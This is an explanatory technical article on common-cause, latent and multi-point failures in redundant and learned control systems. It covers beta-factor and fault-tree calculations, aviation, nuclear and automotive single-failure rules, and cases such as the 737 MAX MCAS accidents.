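# Designing for common-cause and multi-point failures in learned control systems

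## What does it mean for parts of a control system to fail together?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, harm the environment or cause some other catastrophe. Flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and anti-lock brakes are examples. Engineers seldom rely on a single component in such a system. They add a second sensor, a second computer or a second way of stopping, so that an accident requires at least two things to go wrong. This is called redundancy, and it works only as long as the parts do not fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been concerned about failures from a shared cause since the mid-1960s, according to its staff briefing *Expansion of Current Policy to Address Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022).

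The problem takes a new form in learned controllers, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from fitting to data or from reinforcement learning (trial and error under a reward signal). The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US committee report, lists self-driving vehicles, avionics, underwater vehicles and mobile robots among the safety-critical uses of deep learning. Learned controllers are attractive because they are flexible in places that nobody has fully mapped or modelled in advance.

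A vehicle might have two ways to avoid a collision. Cameras feed a learned controller, which steers. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, feeds a monitor, the software that determines whether a state or command is dangerous. When the monitor predicts a collision, the vehicle brakes. The monitor, the switching logic and the braking routine form a safety layer, the part of the design that keeps a learned controller within safe limits. A channel is a complete path from sensing to action that can perform a safety function by itself, so this vehicle has one channel from cameras to steering and another from lidar to brakes. The channels use different sensors, software and actuators. Engineers call such differences diversity, and introduce them so that one cause is less likely to defeat every channel.

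### The multiplication behind redundancy

Suppose that each channel fails once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the vehicle must avoid an obstacle. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail on the same demand is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands, so the system is a thousand times more reliable than either channel. This reliability also looks easier to demonstrate with two channels than with one. A few thousand trials without a failure support a claim of one in 1,000 for each channel, whereas a single channel that fails once in a million demands would need millions of trials.

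Everything here rests on the word "independent". The formula that holds in all cases is

P(both fail) = P(camera channel fails) × P(lidar channel fails, given that the camera channel has failed)

Independence means that the lidar channel is just as likely to fail on the demands that defeat the cameras as on any others, so the last factor equals its ordinary failure rate. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) observe in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that designers typically leave this assumption implicit. Testing each channel separately cannot check it, because such tests do not record how one channel behaves while the other is failing. If the lidar channel fails on one in ten of the demands that defeat the cameras, the pair fails once in 10,000 demands. If it fails on all of them, the pair fails once in 1,000 and the lidar channel adds no protection. Probabilistic analysts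 often express the dependence as one number, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that they assume to disable all redundant channels together. For a safety layer, the corresponding measure is coverage, the probability that the layer prevents an accident given that the controller has created a dangerous situation. In the vehicle, the last factor of the formula is one minus the coverage.

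### Four routes to a double failure

A multi-point failure is a combination of two or more component failures that together cause a hazard none would cause alone. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities covers only one way the vehicle can lose both channels, which is for them to fail independently at about the same time. For example, vibration breaks a camera cable, and within the same few seconds the lidar's motor seizes for an unrelated reason.

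A single cause can disable both channels at once. Fog degrades both camera images and laser returns, and a dead power supply shuts down both sensors. The failure of several components from one shared cause is called a common-cause failure. Older documents call all such events common-mode failures, but that term also has a narrower sense, in which the components fail in the same way. Fog that leads both channels to treat the road as empty causes a common-mode failure in this sense, but fog that hides a pedestrian from the cameras while filling the lidar data with false obstacles does not. In 2022 the NRC staff proposed replacing "common-mode" with "common-cause" in the agency's existing policy, arguing that the broader meaning had always been intended.

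Hardware failures can also share a cause. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, built around different processors. Ashmore and colleagues recount a case in which one aircraft's air conditioning failed and it then lost both computers of one type, because their batch contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. The computers of the other type took over.

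In a cascade, the failure of one part causes the next to fail. For example, if the controller and the monitor run on the same processor and the controller's program takes longer than planned on a crowded scene, the monitor gets too little computing time and predicts a collision too late. Ashmore and colleagues include this mechanism in their criteria for assessing software designs, and name partitioning, which isolates programs from one another, as the standard protection. Partitioning doesn't protect against a shared cause such as fog, which is a good reason to distinguish cascades from shared causes, even though Lundteigen and Rausand class both as dependent failures in *Failures and Failure Classification*, written for students of reliability engineering.

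A latent failure stays undetected until a test or a second failure exposes it. Suppose corrosion breaks the wire that carries the monitor's brake command. Nothing happens at first, because the vehicle does not need that command in ordinary driving. Months later the controller fails to detect a cyclist, and the brakes stay off because the wire is still broken. Lundteigen and Rausand define a failure as an event at a point in time and a fault as the state that follows it, which may last. The longer the fault lasts, the more likely a second failure is to occur during it, so an alarm or a regular test lowers the risk by revealing the fault sooner, without making any part more reliable.

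The US Federal Aviation Administration's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) attributes some accidents, incidents and service difficulties in part to design standards that did too little to control latent failures. The earlier regulations did not prevent certification of an aeroplane in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Safety layers are also prone to latent failures because they act so seldom.

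Real events combine these routes. At NATS, which runs air traffic control in the United Kingdom, recent changes had exposed a latent fault in the main flight server's software. When an action triggered the fault, the server shut down as designed. The standby server ran identical software and also shut down. Ashmore and colleagues report that the outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

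### Random and systematic failures

The NATS standby would have been a sound precaution against a burnt-out circuit board, but it was useless against a flaw in the program. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, distinguishes these two kinds of failure by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation, such as wear. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. It happens again whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Software errors are the obvious example, but Lundteigen and Rausand also cite a valve installed in the wrong direction and a gas detector left covered after commissioning.

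Duplicating a channel helps against random hardware failure because each copy degrades differently. Two lidars from the same production line have bearings that wear out at different times, so the chance of losing both in the same minute is close to the product of the separate chances. But a systematic flaw is present in every copy. Ashmore and colleagues note that running identical software on identical inputs gives no protection against a software fault. Their clearest example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two inertial reference units with the same hardware and software. A numeric overflow shut down the backup unit, the active unit shut down moments later for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

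A long service record is limited evidence that redundant computers will not fail together. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei, which left the aircraft without ground spoilers, thrust reversers or automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The triggering conditions were rare, but they affected all three computers. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles, and Ashmore and colleagues report no other observation of the problem in that time.

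The line between random and systematic failures is not always clear. Some classifications count certain human errors, such as an omission in routine work, as random. The A320's computers failed from heat, a physical cause, but the unsuitable component was a systematic flaw of the batch. Lundteigen and Rausand note that manufacturers' failure rates cover mainly random hardware failures, on the argument that good processes have dealt with the systematic ones. The rates that users experience include both kinds and are often higher. An engineer who multiplies two data-sheet figures has therefore probably left out the failures that copies share.

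### Why a learned controller's errors are systematic

A learned controller's errors are systematic under the definition in IEC 61508, even though they look random. A vehicle may steer correctly around 999 cyclists and then misjudge one who seems no different from the rest. But once training ends, the controller is a fixed calculation from inputs to outputs, so replaying the camera recording of that cyclist produces the same error, even on a new computer running the same model. Some controllers include a random draw in the calculation, so replays can differ, but every copy still has the same raised odds of error on that input.

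The randomness comes from the road. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a systematic failure as occurring when a pre-existing fault meets a condition that can trigger it. They add that if the condition arises at random, one can argue that the failure does too. Low sun on a wet street or a cyclist carrying a ladder may be such a condition. "One failure in 1,000 demands" then describes how often a particular set of roads presents situations that the model gets wrong. The figure may change if the same vehicle is moved to a snowier city.

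The classical account of a systematic failure begins with a mistake that somebody made. With a learned controller, unlike ordinary software, nobody may be able to name that mistake. The National Academies stress that a model is untrustworthy on inputs outside the range of its training data, but engineers have difficulty saying where that range ends, because every camera image is far from every other when compared by raw pixels. They also cannot find the gaps by inspecting the inside of the network. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. Under that standard, the missed cyclist need not involve a fault. Whether or not it is called a fault, the cause is in the model, so every redundant copy of the model contains it.

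Three copies of the controller with a majority vote would therefore protect the vehicle against a broken processor, but not against the model's own errors, because all three copies would miss the cyclist. Giving each copy its own camera helps a little, because small changes in an image can alter a network's output. The National Academies reproduce an example in which a change too slight for the human eye to see leads AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to classify a school bus as an ostrich. But working sensors on one vehicle capture nearly the same scene, so Ashmore and colleagues expect only limited diversity from separate inputs.

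Repeated observations over time have the same problem. An error rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems may have to fail less than once in a billion. The National Academies consider that gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose because errors per image and subsystem failures are different quantities, and a vehicle receives many images of each obstacle. But ten images from the same second show almost the same scene, so an error in one is likely to recur in the others. If the errors were independent instead, the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten would be 0.05 to the tenth power, about one in ten trillion, which would close the gap.

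### Rules and probabilities

Engineers have two established approaches to simultaneous failures. Deterministic rules list the failures that a design must survive. One such rule, the single-failure criterion, requires that a safety function still work after any one credible component failure, meaning one that the rules require the designer to assume will happen, whatever its estimated probability. Under a definition that the FAA proposed for aircraft, a single failure includes any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent, so two sensors that go dead when their shared power supply fails would count as one failure. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) instead lists accident sequences and estimates their frequency and consequences. It does this using minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the undesired event. For the vehicle on a collision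 course, one minimal cut set pairs a controller error with a dead lidar, and another consists only of the failure of the shared power supply. Regulators use both approaches. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance for aircraft systems, contains both a no-single-failure requirement and a method for calculating the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour. The NRC staff's 2022 proposal would let a nuclear plant's designers take either a deterministic or a risk-informed path.

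## How do deterministic rules choose the failures a design must survive?

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines deterministic regulations as those that assess safety "without consideration for event probability or frequency". Designers apply a rule's list of failures this way, but the regulators who write the list often consider frequency, because nobody can design against every imaginable failure.

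### Five rules compared

Nuclear plants, airliners, road vehicles, nuclear fuel factories and power grids each have a well-known rule about single or double failures. One can compare these rules by which failures the designer must assume, which they may leave out, and what must still work.

| Rule | Assumed to fail | Left out | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-failure criterion (nuclear plants) | Any one active component of a safety-related system, on top of the accident itself | Most failures of pipes and other passive parts in fluid systems; in practice, common-cause failures | The safety function, such as cooling the core |
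| 14 CFR 25.1309 (airliners) | Any one component or connection, on any flight | Failures that have their own rules, such as engine bursts; failures that every expert would dismiss | Enough of the aeroplane to avoid a catastrophe |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Any one hardware fault, and pairs in which one fault may lie hidden | Most combinations of three or more independent faults | The safety goal, such as "no full braking without cause" |
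| Double contingency principle (nuclear fuel handling) | Any one unlikely change in process conditions | Two unlikely, independent changes at the same time | The margin against a nuclear chain reaction |
| N-1 rule (power grids) | Any one line, transformer or generator | Most independent outages at the same moment | Supply within safe loads and voltages |

The nuclear rule requires a plant to survive an accident combined with a single equipment failure. For the emergency core cooling system, which replaces water that a reactor has lost, engineers assume that the largest pipe in the cooling circuit has broken and that the plant has lost power from the grid. They then add the worst single failure, in this case the loss of an emergency diesel generator. The remaining equipment must still cool the core, so the plant needs at least two generators. Designers apply the rule to whole components,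 such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, and not separately to the bolts inside them.

The regulation counts several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure. Read literally, this seems to include common-cause failures. George Apostolakis, a member of an NRC advisory committee, raised the point at a committee meeting in June 2005. Hossein Hamzehee, who was presenting the criterion, confirmed that it left out common causes in practice and agreed that it focused on hardware, not causes. If one generator fails to start because of contaminated fuel, a designer who follows this practice may assume that the second starts, even if its fuel came in the same delivery. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA counts failures as one unless the applicant shows that they are independent.

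ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, classifies faults by how they can violate a safety goal. A single-point fault violates the goal by itself, while a dual-point fault does so only together with a second, independent fault. A dual-point fault is latent if neither the vehicle's self-checks nor the driver detects it within a set time. The broken brake wire in the vehicle with the lidar monitor is a latent fault that a brief electrical test at every start would reveal.

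The standard allows some single-point faults. At its most demanding level, ASIL D, they should make up no more than 1 percent of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and latent faults should make up no more than 10 percent of the rest. These targets cover only random hardware faults, so three copies of a controller with the same mistaken model could meet them.

Factories that handle enriched uranium or plutonium have to prevent criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under the double contingency principle, which appears in the American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1, a criticality accident should require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in process conditions. For example, a vessel of uranium powder may be safe as long as it either holds less than a certain mass or stays dry, since water slows neutrons and makes fission more likely. Overfilling the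 vessel is then harmless by itself, and so is a leak from a water pipe above it. But if workers use a hose to wash excess powder out of an overfilled vessel, the two changes are not independent, because the overfilling led to the use of water. Changes are concurrent if the first is still present when the second occurs, even if they begin at different times. If nobody notices the overfilling for a month, a leak at any time in that month would cause an accident.

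In 2000, the NRC also required some of these factories to analyse their own processes for significant potential accidents and identify the items they rely on to prevent them (Reyes, 2005, *Update of the Risk-Informed Regulation Implementation Plan*). The list of failures therefore comes from both the factories and the regulator.

Grid operators call their rule N-1 because it requires a network of N elements to survive the loss of any one. When a line trips, its power shifts at once to other lines, which must not overload. Operators then adjust generation so that the grid can survive the next loss. The grid may therefore tolerate two failures an hour apart even if the same two within a minute would cause a blackout. North American planning standards also list some double outages with a shared cause, such as the loss of two circuits on the same towers. They exempt circuits that share towers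 for a mile or less, although a tower falling within that mile would still cut both circuits.

### The airliner rule

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations grades failure conditions by severity and requires more severe conditions to be rarer. The FAA's guidance assigns numerical probabilities to the grades.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
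|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion | No |

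Catastrophic conditions must be "extremely improbable" (one in a billion), and they must not result from a single failure. For the second requirement, designers assume that any one component or connection fails during any one flight, however unlikely that failure is. A valve that fails once in a trillion hours would still need a backup if its failure could bring down the aeroplane.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Because adding up every hazard was impractical, the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

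1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The authority did not apply this figure to single failures, which it ruled out however improbable they were. The FAA still uses the same numbers, arguing that they have proved acceptable in service when designers combine them with fail-safe design. It warns that they are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

Some failures fall outside the section because other rules cover them, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing. The failure of a single brake part is also excluded, because a separate rule requires that it no more than double the stopping distance. Evacuation slides and emergency lighting are exempt because evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios in which to calculate a probability. The FAA instead prescribes design features and reliability demonstrations for this equipment.

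### The 2024 amendment on hidden failures

The single-failure test does not rule out a catastrophe that needs two failures, even if one of them can stay hidden for months. The one-in-a-billion test may not rule it out either, because it uses the fleet's average risk. If one aeroplane in 250 is flying with a failed backup, that aeroplane is a single failure away from catastrophe, but the other 249 bring the average down.

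A working group recommended limits on such cases to the FAA in 2010, and European regulators introduced them in January 2020. The FAA's amendment took effect in September 2024. It covers any catastrophe that two failures can cause together, if at least one of them could stay latent beyond a single flight. In what follows, an active failure is one that shows itself when it occurs. The applicant has to do the following:

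1. Eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, as far as is practical, for example by adding a monitor that reveals them. Where this is impractical, minimise the time for which they can stay hidden.
2. For each catastrophic pair, show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical.
3. Assume that any one latent failure has already occurred. The average probability that active failures then complete the catastrophe must be "remote", which means on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
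4. Take each active failure in turn and add up the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it. The sum must not exceed 1/1000.
5. Show that the catastrophic condition as a whole is still extremely improbable.

The applicant may skip step 1 if the system would meet its safety targets with the latent failure already present. A design with enough spare channels can qualify.

The FAA's guidance gives a numerical example with unnamed parts, which one can think of as a control surface's main actuator and its backup. Losing both is catastrophic. The backup fails silently 4 times per million hours, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. The main actuator fails once in 10 million flight hours.

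P(backup has failed by the next test) ≈ 4/1,000,000 × 1,000 = 4/1,000

P(both lost) ≈ 4/1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 4 in 10 billion per flight hour

The overall probability is less than half the permitted one in a billion. The design also meets the limit in step 3, because the remaining risk once the backup has already failed is 1 in 10 million per hour. But it exceeds the limit in step 4, since 4/1,000 is four times the limit. Testing the backup every 250 hours would reduce it to 1/1,000.

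The opposite imbalance needs a different remedy. Suppose mechanics test the backup every 10 hours and it fails silently once in a million hours, so the probability of a hidden failure is 1 in 100,000. Two main components depend on this backup, and they fail at rates of 2 and 1 per 100,000 flight hours. The chance of a catastrophe is about 3 in 10 billion per hour, which again looks acceptable. But once the backup has failed, the main components' combined failure rate of 3 per 100,000 hours exceeds the limit in step 3. More frequent tests cannot help, because step 3 assumes the backup has already failed. The designer has to make the main components more reliable or add a third layer of protection.

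A design that only just meets the limits in steps 3 and 4 still exceeds the permitted total by a factor of ten, because 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 100 million. A designer who uses the full allowance for the hidden failure must therefore reduce the active failure rate to about 1 in a million per flight hour. If the active failure rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the probability of the hidden failure must fall to 1 in 10,000.

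The FAA first proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure, except where impractical. Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that this could be burdensome where an accident would take three or more failures together. The final rule makes the limit binding only for catastrophic pairs. For other latent failures, meeting the limit is one acceptable way to show compliance. For these failures, the guidance also allows longer intervals between checks where frequent checks would require invasive work on the flight line, which can introduce new errors.

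These limits do not apply to cars, but the logic of step 3 is useful for any learned controller with a safety layer. In the vehicle with the broken brake wire, the hidden failure is in the safety layer and the active failure is the controller's error. Under the aviation rule, the controller could put the vehicle on a collision course no more than about once in 100,000 hours. That limit would apply however reliable the safety layer was, even if mechanics tested the wire every morning.

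### How a failure becomes "credible"

Regulators have no single procedure for deciding which failures are credible. They use engineering judgement, operating experience, conventions about passive parts and, in some cases, explicit limits on frequency.

The FAA lets aircraft designers ignore a failure on judgement alone, but only if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur. Designers may not use probabilistic methods to make this case. The restriction is sensible, because a calculated probability of one in a trillion usually depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. The NRC similarly maintains in its guidance that expert judgement can be at least as reliable as a numerical model that lacks enough data, especially if there is operating experience from the same or a related industry. For new technology, experts may have no such experience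 to draw on.

Operating experience can also override a calculation. If it indicates that a failure can occur, the FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient. Investigators and regulators can still disagree about which failures a design must survive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that new airliners be able to land safely with a flight control jammed at any possible deflection, including full deflection, unless the manufacturer showed such a jam to be extremely improbable. The FAA responded in 2024 with a narrower rule, which requires designers to consider jams only at any "normally encountered position". The rule also excludes jams immediately before touchdown if the designer has minimised the risk as far as practical.

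The nuclear rule treats active and passive parts differently. Active parts, such as pumps and valves, must move or change state to work, while passive parts, such as pipes, only have to stay intact. A footnote to the regulation described the conditions for considering passive failures in fluid systems as "under development", and it had been there for 34 years when the NRC's advisory committee met in 2005. At that meeting, Ashok Thadani explained that designers had historically not combined a broken pipe with the independent failure of another pipe, though they did have to consider a second break caused by the first. Hamzehee acknowledged that plants had not applied the criterion uniformly to passive components. The FAA is stricter about mechanical parts. Designers cannot assume that a structural element within a system will never fail just because it has been shown to tolerate fatigue and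 damage, since it may fail for other reasons. Exceptions include the main landing gear structure and the control surfaces themselves.

A frequency limit makes a deterministic list depend on probability. One of the FAA's rules concerns flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing or tail. Where the flight controls help to prevent flutter, the designer must consider any double hydraulic failure, any double electrical failure, and any single failure combined with a "probable" hydraulic or electrical failure. A probable failure is one expected at least once in the life of each aeroplane, which means more often than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hydraulic failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours counts as probable, and one that occurs once in a million hours does not. Someone therefore has to estimate failure rates to know which combinations the rule covers.

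The ban on single-failure catastrophes has a similar exception. The FAA may accept that a condition arising from one failure is extremely improbable if the failure is harmful only in extremely remote operating or environmental conditions. On the guidance's scale, "extremely remote" means no more often than about once in 10 million flight hours. The analysis must still assume that the part fails, however reliable it is, but whether the failure counts depends on the probability of those conditions.

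The NRC's *Draft Rule Conceptual Basis and Draft Rule Language for Proposed Rulemaking* notes that the cooling requirements for nuclear plants assume a break of the largest pipe, although engineering and risk studies have found such a break very unlikely. According to Reyes, the agency's commissioners asked in 2003 for an alternative maximum break size based on risk, and in July 2005 they approved publication of a proposed rule. Under such a rule, regulators would use estimates of how often pipes break to choose a size. A designer would then treat that size as a fixed assumption and could do the cooling calculation without mentioning probability, but any error in the estimates would still affect the result.

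### What the rules do well, and where they stop

A reviewer can easily check a design against a deterministic rule by crossing out one component at a time on a drawing of the system and seeing whether the safety function survives. Two reviewers with the same drawing should reach the same answer if they agree on what counts as a component. The check requires no failure rates, so it can be used on a new design with no service record. Apostolakis told the NRC's committee that the engineers who devised the single-failure criterion knew they needed low probabilities of failure but could not calculate them, so they adopted the simplest substitute.

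The criterion can require protection against very unlikely events. At the same meeting, committee member Steve Rosen roughly estimated the probability of a large pipe break combined with a loss of grid power and a failed diesel generator. He multiplied 1 in 100,000 for the break by 1 in 100 for the power loss and 1 in 10 for the generator, and got 1 in 100 million. Hamzehee cited this combination as an example of how the criterion sometimes leads plants to install redundant equipment that adds little to safety.

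Other members immediately questioned the arithmetic. Dana Powers pointed out that the three events might not be independent in an earthquake. Richard Denning noted that Rosen had multiplied the yearly frequency of a pipe break by the yearly frequency of a power loss. The second number should be the probability of losing power within a short time of the break. If the events are independent, that probability is far lower than Rosen's 1 in 100. But a broken pipe shuts down the reactor, and the sudden loss of a large power station can disturb the grid, so the probability could be higher than it would be for independent events. The list requires designers to assume all three events, so they don't have to estimate how likely the events are to occur together.

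In other cases the criterion requires too little. It permits designs that fail after two independent failures, however likely those failures are. It also permits designs in which a shared cause disables every copy of a component, which the NRC addresses for digital systems through a separate policy. Hamzehee said that the criterion alone had not made some systems reliable enough, and that the agency had added rules based on risk studies. One rule covers station blackout, in which a nuclear plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators, and another covers events in which the reactor should shut down automatically but does not. Rosen observed that people had thought the criterion was a bounding approach, one that covers the worst case, "but it turns out not to be".

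Deterministic rules also miss failures in equipment that nobody thought to include. The single-failure criterion applied only to systems classed as safety-related. Committee member Mario Bonaca recalled that the pilot-operated relief valves, which release excess pressure from the reactor's cooling circuit, were not in that class, so analyses of plant disturbances before the Three Mile Island accident never included them. In March 1979 one of these valves stuck open at Three Mile Island. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

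### The Boeing 737 MAX and the classification of hazards

Under section 25.1309, a designer has to judge how severe a failure condition is before knowing whether a single fault is allowed to cause it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high. An aircraft stalls if this angle is too large. The aircraft carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time.

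On 29 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX was reading about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again responded to a false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The ban on catastrophes from single failures did not stop this design because Boeing had not classified the hazard as catastrophic. According to the NTSB's safety recommendation report of September 2019, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the control column and trim switches, and if necessary cut power to the stabiliser motor. On that assumption, the activation would cause extra work for the crew and a smaller safety margin. A single failure may cause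 a major condition as long as it is remote, so the rule did not require MCAS to use a second sensor.

Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the NTSB found that these tests did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning and led to airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to diagnose several apparent problems at once. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew met the same fault and regained control by cutting power to the stabiliser motor. So the response Boeing expected was possible, but Boeing's classification depended on every crew managing it in time.

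Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reached a similar conclusion in its October 2019 final report on the Lion Air accident. It listed the incorrect assumptions about crew response and the incomplete review of cockpit effects among the contributing factors. It found that these had made reliance on a single sensor seem appropriate and allowed it to meet the certification requirements.

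A low classification also reduces the analysis that might expose the mistake. Under the FAA's current guidance, catastrophic conditions usually need a detailed qualitative and quantitative safety analysis. For a major condition, a design review and a satisfactory service history may be enough if the system resembles an earlier one. The same weakness can affect a learned controller with a human driver as its backup. If the designer assumes that the driver will always take over in time, they can classify a collision course as a nuisance and give the controller less protection.

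After the accidents, the US Congress instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of the time pilots need to respond. The 2024 guidance tells applicants to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and acknowledges that engineers cannot yet quantify the probability of crew error. The analysis may still treat the correct response as certain if specialists judge that the crew will recognise the failure and that the workload is not excessive.

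## How does probabilistic risk assessment count simultaneous failures?

In a PRA, analysts have to find the dangerous combinations of failures themselves, whereas a deterministic rule starts from a given list. They use diagrams called event trees, which trace a disturbance forward to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the component failures that could cause it.

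### A small shutdown system

For example, suppose a pump feeds liquid into a heated vessel. If solids block the outlet, the pressure rises, and two shutdown channels are meant to stop the feed. Each has a pressure sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve on the feed line. Closing either valve stops the flow. If neither closes, a relief valve should open and vent the vessel.

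The event tree starts with the blocked outlet and branches wherever a safety function either works or fails. The feed may stop, the feed may continue while the relief valve vents vapour, or both protections may fail and the vessel bursts. Suppose that the outlet blocks once in ten years, the shutdown system fails once in a million demands, and the relief valve sticks once in 100. The frequency of a burst is then

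1/10 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per year

Each factor should be the probability of that branch given everything that has happened on the path. If the deposits that block the outlet also tend to clog the relief valve, 1/100 is too low.

The figure for the shutdown system comes from the fault tree. The top event, "neither valve closes", sits above an AND gate, so it occurs only if channel A and channel B both fail. Each channel failure sits above an OR gate, because the failure of the channel's sensor, logic unit or valve is enough to disable it. Any of the three failures in channel A can combine with any of the three in channel B, so the system has nine minimal cut sets, each a pair of failures.

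Suppose that on each demand a sensor fails with probability 4 in 10,000, a logic unit with probability 1 in 10,000 and a valve with probability 5 in 10,000. Each channel then fails about once in 1,000 demands. For the cut set that contains both valves, the analyst multiplies:

5/10,000 × 5/10,000 = 0.25 in a million

The nine products add up to 1 in a million. Adding them introduces little error, because it only double-counts the rare occasions when two cut sets occur at once. Multiplying the probabilities within each cut set assumes that the failures are independent, but one failure can make another more or less likely. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes two machines that expose each other to heat or vibration, so that when one stops, the other becomes less likely to fail. In most risk analyses, however, the dependence that matters makes joint failures more likely.

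Analysts can put a known shared cause directly into the fault tree. In an example that Rausand adapts, two pressure sensors share a tap, the small connection that carries the pressure to them. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor registers a rise in pressure. A technician may also miscalibrate both sensors. Each of these events is a minimal cut set by itself. If the tap is plugged on 1 in 100,000 demands, it adds 10 in a million to the failure probability, ten times as much as the nine pairs together.

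This approach works for causes that analysts have identified and can estimate. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that PRAs use special analyses for earthquakes, fires and floods, and include shared support systems, such as a common power supply, in the trees. Redundant components can still share a design, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a damp room. Analysts rarely model these influences individually, and instead represent their combined effect with a statistical parameter.

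### The beta-factor calculation

The simplest such parameter is the beta factor, β. If Q is the probability that a channel fails on demand from any cause, β divides it into failures of that channel alone and failures shared by both:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The plant can therefore lose both channels through one shared failure, with probability βQ, or through two separate failures, each with probability (1 − β)Q. Only the separate failures count as independent, so the analyst multiplies those and adds the shared failure:

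P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

For the shutdown system, Q is 0.001. If 5 percent of failures are shared, the result is

(0.95 × 0.001)² + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000009 + 0.00005 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is 51 in a million, about fifty times the estimate of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) that assumes independent failures. Separate failures contribute less than 2 percent of the total.

A third identical channel hardly helps. If all three channels were independent, they would fail together once in a billion demands. Under the beta-factor model, the probability is

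(0.95 × 0.001)³ + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁵

The third channel lowers the result only from 50.9 to 50.0 in a million, because the model assumes that a shared failure disables all three channels. Halving β in the original two-channel system would lower it to 26 in a million. Moving one sensor to its own tap or having different crews maintain the two valves may therefore help more than adding a third channel.

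The assumption that channels fail independently is less accurate for reliable channels than for poor ones. A simultaneous failure is more likely to come from a shared cause than from separate ones roughly whenever β is larger than Q. If each channel failed once in 10,000 demands and β stayed at 5 percent, the true probability of simultaneous failure would be about 500 times the independent estimate.

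The same model gives the probability that one channel fails given that the other has failed. In the shutdown system, this probability is about 51 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 when the other channel's state is unknown. NRC analysts use this kind of calculation after a real component failure to estimate how close the plant came to losing the whole function.

### Groups of three or more

In groups of more than two components, the beta-factor model leaves out partial failures. It assumes that a component fails either alone or with its whole group, so a shared cause cannot disable exactly two or three components in a group of four. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) point out in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that partial failures occur in practice, which forces analysts to compromise when they estimate β.

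The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu proposed in 1987, has a separate parameter for each number of failed components. For a group of m components,

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of recorded failure events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause. An alpha factor is thus the probability that a failure event, once it occurs, involves k components.

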